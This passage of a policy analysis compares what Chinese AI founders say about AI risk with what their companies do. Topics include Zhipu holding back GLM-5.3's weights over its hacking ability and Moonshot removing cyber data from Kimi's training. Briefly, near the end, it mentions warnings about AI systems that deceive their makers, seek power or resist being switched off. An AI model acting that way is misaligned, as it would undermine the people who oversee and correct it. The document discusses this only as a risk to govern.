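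Zhipu listed biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion and politics as the areas it had tested. It did not list "deceptive alignment / autonomy", the option on the form closest to loss of control, although deception was one of the red lines that Zhang Peng had endorsed in March 2024.

All these answers are Zhipu's own account. When asked about its safety research teams, the company said the matter was confidential, while xAI gave a headcount of four. The index's reviewers graded Zhipu D overall in December 2025 and D− in July 2026, with an F for existential safety both times. They criticized its reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" in a strategy for highly advanced AI. Zhipu still had the highest score of the Chinese companies in both editions, though in 2026 it led Alibaba by only 0.88 to 0.87 on a scale that runs to 4.3. The institute did not grade the other four start-ups.

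### The Chinese commitments

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies endorsed the AI Industry Alliance's AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺). The alliance is an industry body with close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect their data and infrastructure, accept outside oversight, and advance research on the safety of frontier AI, particularly agents and robots.

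These promises resemble the Seoul ones, and some of the wording is identical. The Chinese version covers data security and open-source models in more detail. But Singer points out that, unlike the Seoul text, it is not built around red lines and what to do when a model reaches them. A company that had a safety team and had run the tests could therefore release a model it knew to be very dangerous without breaking any of the Chinese promises.

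CAICT, however, checked up on the Chinese commitments by asking signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on matters such as the structure of their safety teams and the data they used for testing. Singer adds that earlier work by the alliance became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. This gave companies a practical reason to sign, since they might help shape the next set of rules, and it makes a signature weaker evidence that a founder was worried about AI.

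Zhipu and MiniMax both signed. Concordia AI and *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, from AI Frontiers, together name nine of the seventeen signatories. Moonshot, StepFun and Baichuan are not among them, but may be among the eight that neither source names.

A slightly expanded version appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutes. It put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing risks from the most advanced systems. AI Frontiers does not list the signatories, so whether any of the five start-ups signed is unconfirmed, though it reports that DeepSeek, which had signed the first version, was absent from the second.

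DeepSeek may still have cared about safety despite its absence. In 2026 it paid for an outside evaluation of one of its models, published that November as Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. Because the findings could have embarrassed DeepSeek, paying for the evaluation is better evidence of concern than a signature would have been.

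CAICT's priorities may explain why Chinese companies have done little about loss of control. In a November 2025 report, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It judged loss of control of AGI to be very severe but unlikely in the near term, and gave it medium-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. But giving a risk lower priority because the technology is immature is questionable when the research needed to control that technology may take many years.

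### Holding back GLM-5.3

CAICT was more worried about hacking. In its November 2025 report, it also assessed fifteen open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts.

Nine months later Zhipu acted on this kind of risk. On 14 August 2026 it announced a new model, GLM-5.3, but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model had become too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* includes a comment from Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given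 safety as a reason for delaying an open release before.

The model card, a document that describes a model for its users, shows why Zhipu was concerned. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the score on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, rose from 77.2 for the previous version to 84.5. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting them, it rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The larger gain was in turning flaws into attacks, the more dangerous skill. Zhipu admitted that these abilities had developed faster than it expected.

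Zhipu also restricted the most sensitive features to vetted security partners and published a ledger of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects, an average of about nine per project. A large project such as Linux might fix its flaws within two weeks, but a project with one unpaid maintainer might take longer.

After the weights became public on 28 August, Zhipu's restrictions could bind only people who used its own service. Cornelißen notes that running the model takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, which rules out most home computers but would hardly stop a well-funded criminal group. A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, that the model's safeguards were weak (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

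The delay still put Zhipu at some disadvantage, since it was by then a listed company in a fast-moving market. But nobody outside the company can tell what test results would have made it wait longer or cancel the release. A published framework of the kind Zhipu had promised in Seoul would have specified those results in advance.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi

Two months later, on 24 October 2026, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company had removed data related to cybersecurity from the text the model learned from and from its reinforcement learning tasks. The model scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5 per cent for a version without these limits, according to InternetUA's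 *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Reuters report.

For an open model, this is a sounder approach than training it to refuse. A model trained to refuse still has the underlying ability, and users who have the weights can often remove the refusals with a little extra training. Teaching the model an ability it never fully learned takes suitable data and more computing power.

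The effect was modest, though. The model's failure rate doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still outperformed Moonshot's previous one. If failures were random, an attacker who tried every task twice would succeed about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.19²). If the model fails because it lacks particular skills, trying again would help much less, and the limits would hinder an attacker more than the score suggests.

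Moonshot said that it did not want to release open weights that would extend the absolute limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. Under this standard, whenever another company releases a more dangerous open model, Moonshot can release a more dangerous one too without breaking its own rule. GLM-5.3 had been public for nearly two months by then, so Zhipu's decision to release it may have raised the level of danger that Moonshot considered acceptable.

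Official pressure may explain Moonshot's restraint. About a week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malicious software and restricting exports of tools that find flaws automatically. But Moonshot had to filter the data before it trained the model, so it must have begun well before the proposal became public. It may have known about the proposal in advance or reached the same conclusion as the officials.

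### Concordia AI's risk index

In late 2025, Concordia AI began publishing results from its own monitoring platform, which tests models from many companies in four areas. The platform gives each model a risk index that rises with the model's dangerous abilities and falls as its safeguards improve. The first results appear in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

| Area | Rise in the highest index over one year |
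|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

These figures track the highest score any model had reached so far, so they can never go down. They show that the riskiest models became riskier, but not that the typical model did. Scores for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas.

The index for cyberattacks for MiniMax's models, by contrast, rose early in the year and then declined, as it did for models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. MiniMax's models were presumably becoming more capable, so the decline suggests that their safeguards improved faster than their abilities. Yan Junjie did not mention this kind of danger in any of his reported remarks.

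In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the industry, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

### Words and acts side by side

In the table, "none reported" means only that no specific measure is publicly known. The scores use the 0 to 4 remark scale, and "IDAIS" stands for the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

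| Company | Most serious remark or signed statement | Company commitments | Framework published by December 2025 | Safety measures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Zhang signed an IDAIS warning of existential risk (4) | Seoul, May 2024; Chinese, December 2024 | No | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights and restricted some features |
| Moonshot | Yang would not rule out the end of civilisation (4) | Not Seoul; Chinese unconfirmed | No | Removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training |
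| MiniMax | Yan named no risk (0) | Seoul, February 2025; Chinese, December 2024 | No | None reported |
| StepFun | Jiang named no risk (0); co-founder Zhu signed an IDAIS warning of loss of control (at least 3) | Not Seoul; Chinese unconfirmed | No | None reported |
| Baichuan | Wang compared AGI with nuclear bombs (4) | Not Seoul; Chinese unconfirmed | No | None reported |

The table does not show whether any of the founders signed two well-known public statements. The first, from May 2023, is a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It would score 4, but it requires nothing of a company, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. The second, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Signing the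 second would be much better evidence of concern, because a founder would be asking governments to forbid something the company might want to build.

The table also leaves out the prospectuses that Zhipu and MiniMax published before their listings, so it does not show whether the legal duty to disclose risks led either company to mention loss of control. Because that duty exists to protect investors, a prospectus is likely to treat a harmful model as a source of fines, lawsuits and lost customers, even if the founder privately fears something far worse. Any mention of loss of control could as easily have come from a careful lawyer as from a worried founder.

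Two companies took a specific measure in 2026, and both are among the three whose founders scored 4, not the two whose founders scored 0. This is only weak evidence that the companies whose founders spoke most gravely also did the most, because the same result would occur three times in ten if the two measures were distributed among the companies at random.

A better explanation is that companies held something back once they had something dangerous to release. By 2026 Zhipu and Moonshot were making some of the most capable open models in the world. Baichuan had turned to medicine and no longer trained giant general models, so its lack of a comparable measure does not prove that Wang's warning was empty. MiniMax is a harder case, because it was still making general models and had twice promised in writing to manage severe risks.

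The measures also addressed a different risk from the one in the founders' gravest remarks. Yang had raised the possibility of a model with its own intentions, and Zhang had signed a warning about systems that seek power and deceive their makers. Their companies restricted help for human hackers, which would score only 2. Hacking was a practical place to start because the ability is easy to measure, the victims could include a company's own customers, and officials were already paying attention. A developer can also remove much of the training data relevant to hacking, but no comparable body of text exists whose removal would ensure that a model lets people switch it off.
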